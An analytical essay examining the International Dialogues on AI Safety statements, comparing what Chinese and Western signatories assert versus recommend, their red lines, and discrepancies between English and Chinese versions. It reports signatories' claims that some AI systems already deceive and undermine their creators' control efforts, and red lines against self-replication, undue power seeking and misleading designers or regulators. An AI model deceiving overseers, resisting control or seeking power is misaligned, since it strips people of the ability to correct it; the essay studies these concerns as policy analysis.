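# What the IDAIS Statements Show About Shared Chinese and Western Beliefs on AI Risk

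## The five meetings and the question they raise

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of closed meetings at which scientists and governance experts from China, the West and elsewhere discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Four computer scientists convened the first in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao both hold the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Four more meetings have followed, and each of the five ended in a statement, in English and Chinese, that participants signed by name.

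Such texts attract notice because China and the United States are rivals in AI, and people do not expect a Tsinghua dean and a Berkeley professor to sign the same warning. It is less clear whether the signatures are evidence of agreed knowledge or of something weaker, such as a shared wish that governments would be careful. Agreed knowledge here means claims about the world that a group accepts as true on grounds its members also accept.

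### Organisers, dates and themes

FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, organised the first meeting with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at Berkeley, and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private policy discussions at a country house near Oxford. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023) gives the meeting's aims as building a shared understanding of the risks, informing talks between governments, and preparing for cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction. The first aim is a task for researchers and the other two are closer to diplomacy, so from the start the series has had two jobs that can make conflicting demands on a text.

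Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop the Oxford meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which has run the series since. SAIF started in 2023 as a project under FAR.AI's financial sponsorship. FAR.AI announced SAIF's independence in May 2025 in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), but another FAR.AI page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates the split to the second half of 2024. The two organizations remain close, and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity.

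The organisers state on the IDAIS website that SAIF takes no money from corporate AI labs, which removes one obvious reason to suspect the statements. SAIF is still not neutral on AI risk, and does not claim to be. Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* commits the organisation to global coordination "that minimizes extreme AI risks", so the host of every meeting since Beijing already holds that such risks exist and that states should act on them together.

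| Statement | Date | Place | Hosts | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2023 | October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | FAR.AI, CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | Risks from advanced AI in general |
| Beijing 2024 | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace, Beijing | SAIF, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice 2024 | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci, Venice | SAIF, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good; emergency preparedness |
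| Shanghai 2025 | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | SAIF, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and loss of human control |
| London 2026 | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society, London | SAIF, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse with the help of AI |

In these texts, a red line is a behaviour or capability that the signatories think no AI system should have. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

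Published accounts differ on some details of the early meetings. The organisers' website lists the Oxford meeting under 31 October, but that is the day CHAI released the text. CHAI's press release that day, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), says the meeting took place "earlier this month". *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, in the Berggruen Institute's own magazine, Noema, places the meeting at Bletchley Park, where the British government's AI Safety Summit opened the day after the release.

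### From discussion to signature

The organisers have described the procedure only in outline. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the scientists in Beijing spent the first day on technical and governance questions, and that this discussion "culminated in a consensus statement". On the second day they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. Venice followed much the same order, with first-day sessions on early warning thresholds, national AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. According to *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), from Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, these discussions "became the basis" of the text, which the scientists presented to visiting policymakers on the second day. In Shanghai, a meeting with officials and company executives also followed the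 technical talks.

Slightly more information is available about the London meeting. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), from Tsinghua IIIS, which Yao heads, reports that the participants both drafted and signed the statement within the three days.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety work, counts 24 signatories at the Beijing meeting. Two dozen people seldom write an agreed text from scratch in one day of talks, so it seems likely that somebody arrived with a draft. If so, most of the signatories agreed to wording that other people had chosen. Their agreement is still worth something, but a person who has argued over a sentence before signing it has probably thought harder about whether it is true.

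The delay between meeting and publication varied. The Venice press release, EIN Presswire's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), is dated 16 September, eight days after the meeting closed. Tsinghua's AI industry institute (AIR) posted the London text on 27 May, more than five weeks after the signing, in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

The organisers do not mention an earlier draft, a disputed sentence, or a participant who declined to sign in any of these accounts. The lack of information about refusals matters most, because twenty-four signatories would be near-unanimity in a room of twenty-five but only a faction in a room of sixty. A signature is also not proof that the signatory sat through the discussion. Tobin reported in the *New York Times* that Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined the Venice signatories remotely.

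The kind of conversation that took place also matters. *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advises organisers of such meetings to promote "collaborative truth-seeking" and to avoid the spirit of a negotiation. Readers may not be able to tell from a statement alone whether it contains what participants came to think through joint inquiry or only what nobody vetoed in a negotiation.

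Still, the IDAIS organisers chose to ask for names. Concordia AI (2024) co-hosted a closed workshop on AI safety testing in Singapore that December, with over 20 researchers and professionals from more than six countries. It issued a summary that did not attribute views to individuals and was not to be read as the participants' endorsement of the whole text. An IDAIS signatory gives up that protection and can expect journalists, colleagues and employers to hold them to the statement.

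### Four things a signature might show

Take Andrew Yao's name under the London 2026 statement. A reader might treat it as evidence for any of these propositions:

- Yao believes what the statement says.
- Yao and the other signatories believe it for the same reasons.
- Yao's colleagues, the AI researchers who were not at the meeting, believe it.
- Yao's university believes it, or the Chinese government does.

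Newspaper reports about what "Chinese and Western scientists" think tend to slide from one of these to another. The same signature supports them very unequally, and a standard tool from probability theory, the likelihood ratio, makes it possible to see why. The ratio compares how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

P(Yao signs | hypothesis true) ÷ P(Yao signs | hypothesis false)

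Suppose, with invented numbers, that Yao would sign 90% of the texts he believed and 10% of the texts he doubted. His signature is then nine times as likely if he believes the text, so a reader who started at even odds that he believed it should move to nine to one. But Yao would presumably sign a warning he believed whether or not most Chinese AI researchers agreed with it. His signature is therefore about as likely in either case, and the reader learns almost nothing from it about his colleagues' beliefs.

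People often reach the same conclusion from different premises, so thirty signatures under a conclusion do not show that the signatories have the same reasons for it. When a statement gives its reasons, the signatories also endorse those reasons to some degree, though a signatory may care a good deal about the warning and very little about the paragraph that supports it.

What governments believe is harder to judge. A prominent academic in Beijing may well hesitate to sign something that the authorities plainly oppose, so a signature is some evidence that they tolerate the text, but they could do so without believing it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, classes the Oxford and Beijing statements as products of Track II dialogue, meaning talks between unofficial participants from rival states, often with officials'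 knowledge. The report also credits such initiatives with informing later official negotiations. Even if they had that influence, officials can use a text without sharing its writers' beliefs.

### Haas's test for a community of knowledge

IDAIS might be what political scientists call an epistemic community. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening article of a special journal issue on expertise and international policy, defines this as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge there. Its members share four things. They hold the same principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act. They also share causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field, and hence about which policies would lead to which results. They have common notions of validity, their own criteria for what counts as knowledge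 in the field. Finally, they share a policy enterprise, a set of practices they direct at those problems in the conviction that people will be better off for it.

Two of the marks are easy to grant here. The signatories share the value of avoiding catastrophe, though almost everyone else does too, and they have a policy enterprise, since they have met five times to issue recommendations. It is less clear whether they share causal beliefs and tests of validity. Do they agree on how an AI system would come to do great harm, and would they accept the same kinds of evidence for it?

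Haas classified groups by whether their members share principled beliefs, or values, and whether they share causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community share both. Members of a profession may share only the causal beliefs, while members of an interest group or a social movement share only the values. If the IDAIS signatories agreed only that AI should be safe, they would belong with the social movements, regardless of their scientific credentials.

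Haas also argued that members of an epistemic community, unlike those of an interest group, would withdraw from the policy debate if they encountered anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs. This is a demanding criterion, and nobody can apply it to a group that has not yet said what would count as an anomaly.

Tests of validity are even harder to observe. One signatory may fear loss of control because AI models deceived their testers in laboratory experiments. Another may rely on a general argument about how any capable system would behave in pursuit of a goal, and regard the experiments as illustrations. Both would sign the same sentence today, but if the experiments failed to replicate next year, only the first signatory's view would change. In September 2026, Bengio made a related distinction as co-chair of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. He separated what scientists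 know about the risks from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, an area where experts still disagree, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

Haas recommended that researchers establish a community's beliefs from its members' early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches, biographical accounts and interviews. By that standard a joint statement is one document among many, and not the most revealing, since no single member fully controls its wording. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that the concept of an epistemic community had developed little since 1992 and that most scholars had applied it narrowly, to groups of scientists and in single case studies. Haas required members to have a strong claim to a body of knowledge that society values, but not to be natural scientists,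 so his definition can include the governance experts and company executives who also sign IDAIS statements.

### Three objections, and a distinction between sentences

A sceptic can object that the organisers chose participants who were already sympathetic, so their agreement reflects who was invited more than the state of opinion in the field. A sceptic can also object that the signatories signed as individuals and did not commit any university, company or ministry. A third objection is that the statements recommend more than they assert, so people who disagree about the facts could sign the same text. Al-Sibai, in *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, raised a similar objection to the Venice text, which she found "big on what needs to be done" and "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might arise.

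Assessing that complaint requires separating empirical claims, which describe how things are or will be and could turn out false, from prescriptions, which set out what governments, companies or researchers should do. The London 2026 statement contains both. Its signatories predict that, within a year, groups and individuals outside government who have very little capacity of their own will be able to use some of the cyberattack capabilities of a state. That prediction can be checked by the spring of 2027, though people may disagree over which capabilities count. The signatories also write that governments "should urgently accelerate work to harden critical systems against AI-enabled attacks". No event could show that sentence to be false, and a person who thought the prediction overblown could still sign it in good conscience, reasoning that hospitals and power grids need better protection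 against ordinary criminals anyway.

Some sentences are both recommendations and statements of belief. The same signatories write that coordinated action by developers, governments and others "is necessary if we are to prevent societal-scale harm". Most readers will take this as a recommendation, but it also contains a causal belief of the kind Haas had in mind, that anything less than coordinated action would fail. A signatory who thought a few careful companies could manage the problem alone would have had reason to object.

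## What the statements assert and what they recommend

One sentence can hold both a recommendation and a belief, so counting them requires a rule. The count below uses four categories: prescriptions, forecasts about what will or may happen, empirical claims about the present or the past, and value judgements, which call something good or bad without asking anyone to act.

A sentence counts as a prescription if any part of it asks for action, even if it also fits another category. Sentences that call something "critical" or "necessary" also count as prescriptions, because a reader in government will take them as requests. So do sentences that only describe how a proposed body or method would work. A sentence that combines a fact about the present with a prediction counts as a forecast. The count excludes headings, a footnote and one sentence in the Beijing statement about the signatories'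 plans for later meetings.

The opening paragraph of IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), contains empirical claims, a forecast and prescriptions. The signatories first make the empirical claim that advances in AI are bringing closer a world in which machines match and then surpass human intelligence. They then write that "experts agree" such systems will probably arrive in the coming decades. This is also an empirical claim, because it reports an opinion, and a survey of experts could refute it whatever happened to the technology. The next claim, that loss of human control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", is a forecast. The signatories also regret that nobody has yet developed the science to control such systems, which is another empirical claim. They end with two prescriptions, that the global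 nature of the risks makes it necessary to treat AI safety as a global public good, and that humanity must prepare for catastrophes that could arrive at any time. These prescriptions rest on the beliefs that the risks are global and that catastrophe could come at any time, and a reader could reasonably want to count those beliefs as assertions too.

The figures in this table are our own counts. We used the English texts that CHAI published for the Oxford statement and Tsinghua AIR published for the London statement, and copies of the Beijing and Venice statements in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

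| Statement | Sentences | Empirical claims | Forecasts | Value judgements | Prescriptions | Prescriptions as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2023 | 22 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 17 | 77% |
| Beijing 2024 | 28 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 24 | 86% |
| Venice 2024 | 59 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 46 | 78% |
| London 2026 | 67 | 22 | 9 | 1 | 35 | 52% |

Shanghai 2025 has no row because the full text was not available for the count. The discussion of Shanghai below relies on the organisers' summary and on sentences that they and others have quoted from the statement.

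A second reader would sort some sentences differently. The most debatable choice was to count sentences that only call something needed, critical or key as prescriptions, because "decisive action is required to avoid catastrophe" is arguably a causal claim. Reclassifying all of these would lower the prescriptive share to 55% for Oxford, 71% for Beijing, 58% for Venice and 43% for London. London's bullet points also open with twelve imperative headings, such as an instruction to protect critical infrastructure, and counting these as sentences would raise its share to 59%. In every version, Beijing is the most prescriptive of the four and London the least.

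The only entry in the column of value judgements is the London signatories' remark that cooperation between developers and the police "would be welcome". Nobody in these texts argues that mass death would be bad, presumably because nobody expected a reader to dispute it.

### The claims and their hedges

The Oxford statement makes all five of its claims in one paragraph. The signatories wrote that people could easily bypass the safety filters on existing AI systems, and that these systems produced convincing misinformation and might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They saw a "serious risk" that future systems would escape human control. They added that even aligned systems, which do what their designers intend, could destabilise or disempower existing institutions. This is the only claim in the series about harm that involves neither a malicious user nor a misaligned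 system, and the Beijing, Venice and London statements do not repeat it. Finally, the signatories said they believed that AI "may pose an existential risk" in the coming decades, that is, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

That last claim is hedged twice, because a risk is already a matter of probability and "may" adds a further one. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign the sentence, and so could someone who puts it at 50%. Their signatures would show that neither thinks the chance is zero, but they would still disagree about most of the important questions.

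The Beijing signatories hedged further in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which says that unsafe development, deployment or use of AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks" within our lifetimes. The words "or even" allow people who expect disasters but not extinction to sign. The word "unsafe" weakens the claim more, because it makes the sentence close to a truism. Hardly anyone would deny that unsafe use of a powerful technology may be dangerous, and the interesting question is how much current development is unsafe.

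Only three other sentences in the Beijing text make claims. The signatories wrote that the risks from misuse and loss of control could grow greatly as AI approaches or surpasses human intelligence. They also wrote that research combined with prudent governance could reduce most of the risks, and that coordination between scientists and governments helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. The claim about the Cold War is the statement's only empirical one, and no sentence is devoted to describing an AI system that existed in March 2024.

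The signatories made more claims in Venice, but three of the nine empirical ones concern diplomacy, such as the observation that states had set up AI safety institutes after two summits. Among the more substantive claims, they held that testing gives only a "coarse-grained" understanding of a model, which is not enough to guarantee the safety of an advanced one. They also said that advanced AI systems may increasingly interact with one another, creating risks that are hard to predict from tests on a single system.

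*International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the IDAIS organisers' website, quotes the Shanghai signatories as emphasising that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". A system has the capability if it can undermine its makers' controls when somebody sets it up to do so, and the propensity if it tends to do so without such a push. The signatories asserted both, but only of "some" systems. According to the organisers' summary, they supported the claim with several examples and case studies.

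Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes this change from earlier IDAIS statements, which had placed the risks largely in the future. Concordia AI's chief executive signed the Shanghai text, so the observation comes from inside the group, but the count supports it for Beijing. The Shanghai signatories still had to reason from the present to the future. Concordia AI also quotes them as warning of growing evidence that advanced future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (古, 2025), a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, describes the same reasoning: existing systems have deceived their developers, so systems more intelligent than people might one day escape human control, or criminals might exploit them, with disastrous results. A reader can accept that existing systems have deceived their developers and still doubt that conclusion.

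By the London statement, the claims had become numerous and specific. The signatories wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable available, can carry out cyberattacks that used to take specialists weeks, and can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. In biology, they wrote, frontier systems had gone in two years from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. They cited controlled studies in which AI systems helped people with virology protocols substantially more than the internet alone did. They added that genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, had already generated viable new organisms. A specialist could check these claims against the underlying research and say if any are wrong.

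The London signatories forecast that non-state actors will gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wrote "will" where the Oxford and Beijing signatories had written "may", though they qualified the forecast with "on current trajectories" and "certain". The forecasts around it are harder to disprove. The signatories expected some damage but thought that urgent action could still keep it below the scale of a whole society, so if the year passes without a disaster, they could say that the warning worked. They could not defend the forecast about access to capabilities in this way, which makes it the better test of what they believed.

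### The five red lines and the other demands

The Beijing signatories proposed five red lines and described the list as incomplete:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** People must explicitly approve and assist before an AI system can copy or improve itself. The line covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability.
- **Power seeking.** No AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
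- **Assisting weapon development.** No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

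The red lines were proposals, though Silicon UK's headline, *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, makes them sound like a discovery of the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Their wording left open how much power is "undue" and how much help with a weapon is "substantial", so two signatories could agree on the power-seeking line and then disagree about every actual system. The Venice signatories conceded something like this six months later, when they wrote in their "Consensus Statement" that "we need to build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines".

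The other main demands changed from meeting to meeting:

| Demand | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 (from summaries) | London 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Mandatory for models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies | For models and training runs above compute or capability thresholds | Part of a minimum set of measures for all states | Not mentioned | None |
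| Red lines | Governments should define them and shut down any system that crosses one | Five, as above | Beijing's lines, plus early-warning thresholds | Global and verifiable | None; capability thresholds for cyber risks |
| Money for safety | At least one third of AI R&D | At least one third of AI R&D budgets | A "significant fraction" of global AI R&D | No figure | No figure |
| Safety assurance by developers | Proof, to regulators' satisfaction, that systems will not cross red lines | Convincing evidence, up to mathematical proof | A safety case, open to independent audit | Evaluations, attempts to break the model, monitoring | Testing before deployment, delayed release where warranted |
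| Verification | Independent audits of developers | International audit of national rules | Methods for checking developers and, later, other states | An international body to coordinate it | National capacity to evaluate models |
| Access controls | None | General measures against the spread of dangerous technologies | None | Not mentioned | Identity checks; early access for defenders |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already submit such cases. Verification in the Venice text means techniques that let one party check another's claims about an AI system without relying on trust, for example through audit trails in software or special mechanisms on AI chips.

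The Oxford and Beijing statements both call for one third of AI R&D budgets to go to safety. The Venice statement circulates in two English versions. In AGORA's copy, new funds for safety and verification research should grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI spending, while Noema's copy sets a target of "a third". For the safety case, AGORA's copy would require developers to submit a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, while Noema's would require them to show a low probability of harm in a "transparent, explainable manner". One version presumably replaced the other, but the organisers have not published an account of the drafting, so it is unclear who wanted the changes or whether all the signatories saw both. The London statement does not include the one-third figure.

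### How far the objection holds

The Beijing statement clearly supports the objection that the IDAIS statements recommend more than they assert. Six in seven of its sentences are prescriptions, and only two of the remaining four are about the danger of AI. Both are hedged, and neither explains how AI would cause harm, so readers learn very little about why the signatories believe that AI could kill everyone.

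The Oxford text has nearly as high a share of prescriptions as Venice, but it contains more that a reader could dispute. One paragraph describes dangers and several ways they could arise. A sceptic who thinks that AI systems will stay firmly under human control would have had to accept a sentence that contradicts this view before signing. This is a reason to be careful with the percentages, since a statement with one bold claim among fifty recommendations could be better evidence of shared belief than one with twenty bland claims and no recommendations.

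The objection mostly fails for the Shanghai statement. The organisers list three calls for action much like those of earlier years, but the signatories based them on a new claim, that some existing systems were already resisting control. This claim could be false today, and a researcher who thought the deception experiments were artefacts of odd test conditions would have had good reason not to sign. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* instead credits the Shanghai signatories with the first global call to keep AI systems aligned and under human control. But the Oxford signatories had made that recommendation almost two years earlier, writing in 2023 that advanced systems "must be demonstrably aligned" with their designers' intent and that people must retain sufficient control over them.

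The objection is weakest for the London statement, in which 31 of 67 sentences describe the world or predict its future, compared with 4 of 28 in the Beijing statement. But few people know enough about both operating systems and virology to check the whole London text, so a computer scientist who signed the biology section probably relied on a colleague's word. Trusting a competent colleague is a reasonable way to form a belief, but it means that thirty signatures under a sentence about pathogen design may represent the independent judgement of only a few people.

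### What a recommendation reveals about belief

A defender of the Beijing text can reply that recommendations imply beliefs. Demanding that AI systems never copy themselves without human approval makes sense only if one thinks that they could do so, now or later, and that it would be dangerous. One must also think that a ban could do some good, and the Beijing signatories wrote that it is possible to keep AI systems from crossing the lines. On this view, each of the five red lines implies a claim about what AI may become able to do.

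Later statements give the reply some support, because they made two of these implicit claims explicit. In 2024 the signatories wanted no system to be able to mislead its designers consistently, and in 2025 they wrote that some systems already undermined their creators' efforts to control them. In 2024 they also wanted no system to be able to carry out damaging cyberattacks autonomously, and in 2026 they wrote that some systems can execute operations that once needed specialists. They did not declare either red line crossed, and the later sentences do not exactly match the earlier ones. Still, the signatories seem to have had specific dangers in mind when they drew the lines.

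People can support the same measure for very different reasons. One signatory might support the line on self-replication out of fear that a superhuman system will spread beyond anyone's control and take over. A security engineer might expect something like a computer worm, expensive to clean up but not catastrophic. An official might dislike the idea of software running where nobody has licensed it. All three could sign. One can infer from their signatures that each sees some danger in self-replicating AI, but they do not share a belief about what it would lead to, and Haas required the members of an epistemic community to share causal beliefs.

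The inference is also weak about how strongly anyone believes. Suppose a signatory supports a measure when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Let p be the probability, in their view, that the measure prevents some harm, L the size of the harm and C the cost of the measure. They will support it if

p × L > C, or in other words p > C ÷ L

Where the harm is human extinction, C ÷ L can be very small. A person who thinks extinction would be ten thousand times as bad as the burden of the measure should sign if they put the probability of extinction above 0.01%. So a signatory's support for a measure implies only that they put the probability of harm above some minimum, and the smaller the measure's burden, the lower that minimum is.

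A costly demand should be stronger evidence of belief, and someone who asks for one third of all AI research spending should think the danger considerable. But C in the formula is the cost the signatory expects to bear, and most professors would not pay. Some might gain, because the Oxford signatories also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in the same proportion. Zhang Peng's signature is more interesting because IDAIS lists him as a Beijing signatory and as chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of the kind that would have had to provide the third. Either he took the danger seriously or he was confident that his company would never have to pay.

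The Beijing signatories agreed that AI systems could have certain abilities and that these would be dangerous enough to forbid. Their text does not show that they agreed on how great the danger would be, how soon it might arise or how it would come about.

### From extinction to terrorists and criminals

The focus of the statements has also shifted since 2023. The Oxford and Beijing statements discuss existential risk, while the London statement focuses on non-state actors, which a footnote defines as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The worst outcomes it describes are mass casualties and crippled infrastructure, with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake". It mentions loss of control once, in the second-to-last sentence, as one of the broader risks ahead.

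The change was less abrupt than the first and last statements suggest. By September 2024, the Venice signatories were already writing of catastrophic risks instead of "existential" ones. Misuse had also been a concern throughout. The first danger the Oxford signatories described was "malicious actors misusing frontier AI systems", and their next sentence mentioned terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Nor was the change steady, since the Shanghai signatories returned to loss of control for a whole meeting. Both subjects seem to have been present from the start, and the London signatories took up misuse.

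On one reading, the signatories followed the evidence. In 2023 they could only speculate about most of these dangers. By 2026 they had measurements of what AI systems could do in cyberattacks and biology, so they wrote about those areas. This fits the loss of hedges, since people who want a safe, agreeable text do not usually make predictions about the next twelve months. It also fits the signatories' own account that the trouble in cybersecurity is an early instance of a wider problem, with AI capabilities growing faster than the world can prepare for them.

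A less flattering reading is that the signatories retreated to a position that rival states already share. No government has to defend terrorists, so American and Chinese signatories can agree on a threat from non-state actors without either side being blamed. The London statement uses "state-level" cyberattack capabilities as its measure of the danger but doesn't mention states that use those capabilities themselves. The Oxford statement had called on governments to "rein in reckless competition", and the Venice statement had called for an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks. The London statement omits both demands, along with the earlier red lines.

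If this was a retreat, it is not clear who forced it. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* is the organisers' own account, so it is not impartial, but it describes Chinese officials as enthusiastic about the Beijing statement, which mentions existential risk. The signatories in Shanghai wrote about loss of control and presented their statement to senior officials. The World AI Conference opened in the same city a day after their meeting closed, and Concordia AI reports that Premier Li Qiang argued there that humanity should always control AI.

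Chinese leaders went further after London. At the 2026 conference, President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and prevent malicious use, as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, an American non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it would be likely to pick encouraging remarks. But DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion of the speech from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, also treats the remark as Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI.

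The DigiChina discussion also cautions that it is unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the sense AI safety researchers use. An essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, pointed to a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. If so, people on both sides can endorse "human control" while meaning different things by it. That counts somewhat against the retreat reading, because signatories looking for comfortable common ground could have used the vague language of control. They instead chose a subject on which they could turn out to be wrong within a year.

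Another possible explanation is that each meeting has a theme. London's was AI-enabled attacks, so its statement would mostly be about attacks even if the signatories' beliefs had not changed since the Shanghai meeting nine months earlier.

The theme and the new evidence explain the London statement's claims well enough, but they explain its missing recommendations less well. The Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements all included registration, and the London statement does not. Nothing learned about cyberattacks between 2024 and 2026 makes it less useful for a government to know which powerful models exist, and it would be difficult to require tests before release, as the London signatories want, without some kind of register. The omission looks more like a judgement about what governments would accept than a change of mind about AI.

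## The English and Chinese wording compared

The English and Chinese versions of the IDAIS statements sometimes differ on how likely a danger is or how much damage it would do. If the signatories shared precise beliefs about AI risk, a careful translation should preserve them.

The English text seems to have come first. Tsinghua AIR labels its Chinese text of the London statement an official translation and prints the "English original" below it. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) uses the same labels for the Venice statement. For Oxford, CHAI printed the two texts one after the other without saying which was the original, but Tsinghua AIR called the English the original when it posted the same Chinese text. So the participants probably settled the wording in English, and a China-based signatory may have signed before any Chinese version existed.

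### Differences of degree

The table lists ten places in the Oxford, Venice and London statements where the Chinese is stronger or weaker than the English.

| Statement | English | Chinese | Literal meaning of the Chinese | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2023 | AI "may pose" an existential risk | 将……构成 | will pose | Stronger |
| Oxford 2023 | Developers "should" satisfy regulators that systems will not cross red lines | 必须 | must | Stronger |
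| Venice 2024 | Human-level AI is "likely" in the coming decades | 可能会 | may | Weaker |
| Venice 2024 | Many experts expect it "imminently" | 会更快 | will be sooner | Weaker |
| Venice 2024 | Checks before deployment are "not sufficient" | 远不够充分 | far from sufficient | Stronger |
| London 2026 | "Some damage is now likely" | 难以避免 | hard to avoid | Stronger |
| London 2026 | "Significant damage is likely" within a year | 可能 | may | Weaker |
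| London 2026 | Cyberattacks with AI are "already upon us" | 已近在眼前 | already close at hand | Weaker |
| London 2026 | "Trillions of dollars" at stake | 数千亿美元 | hundreds of billions of dollars | Smaller |
| London 2026 | "Millions of lives" at stake | 数千万条生命 | tens of millions of lives | Larger |

The change from "may" to "will" in the Oxford statement affects its boldest claim. The English has two hedges, "may" and "risk", and the Chinese keeps only "risk". The Chinese still does not predict extinction, but someone who thought that AI might well stall before it could threaten anybody's survival could sign the English sentence and would have to object to the Chinese one. The usual Chinese word for "may", 可能, appears three times earlier in the same paragraph, once in the sentence about AI escaping human control, so the translator clearly knew how to express it. Perhaps the translator chose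 将, which marks the future, because of the phrase "in the coming decades".

The Oxford demand about regulators also differs in substance between the two versions. The Chinese requires developers to obtain the regulators' approval (批准) by proving that their systems will not cross the red lines. That sounds like a licensing system. The English is close to this, since developers would have to satisfy the regulators, but it does not mention approval.

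The Venice signatories' remark about when human-level AI will arrive is softer in Chinese in three places. "Experts agree" is "experts generally agree" (普遍认同) in the Chinese, "likely" is "may", and "imminently" is "sooner". English readers learn that many experts think human-level AI is about to arrive, while Chinese readers learn only that many experts expect it sooner than some unspecified point in the coming decades, which could easily mean fifteen years from now.

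The Chinese sentence about checks before deployment is worded more strongly than the English but is narrower in scope. The English states as a principle that no amount of testing before release is enough on its own. The Chinese applies only to current (当前) tests and safeguards, so a reader could conclude that better ones might be enough.

The Chinese version of the London statement translates "likely" in two ways. The English text uses the word for both some damage and significant damage, but the Chinese describes some damage as hard to avoid and significant damage as only possible. The translator may have done this deliberately, since some damage is more probable than significant damage and only the Chinese text makes that explicit. Still, Chinese readers get a weaker warning about serious harm in the coming year.

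The Chinese translation of the London forecast about cyberattack capabilities is mostly faithful. In both languages, non-state actors "will" (将) gain some state-level capabilities within the next year. But the English phrase "minimal capacity" is ambiguous, and people at Tsinghua have read it in two ways. In the official translation, these actors have extremely limited resources (资源极为有限). In Tsinghua AIR's own Chinese summary, on the same page, they have limited technical ability (技术能力有限), and Tsinghua IIIS's English summary likewise has "minimal technical capacity". A well-funded group with no skilled hackers would fit only the second reading. Two signatories could therefore disagree in spring 2027 about whether the same events had fulfilled the forecast.

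Tsinghua AIR's summary also replaces "will" with 有望, roughly "are expected to", which Chinese writers normally keep for welcome developments.

### A factor of ten in both directions

The clearest mismatch is in the figures for money and lives. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousand (万) and by a hundred million (亿), so "trillions" should be 数万亿 and "millions" should be 数百万. The translation uses 千 ("thousand") where the first figure needs 万 and the second needs 百 ("hundred"), which makes the money ten times too small and the death toll ten times too large.

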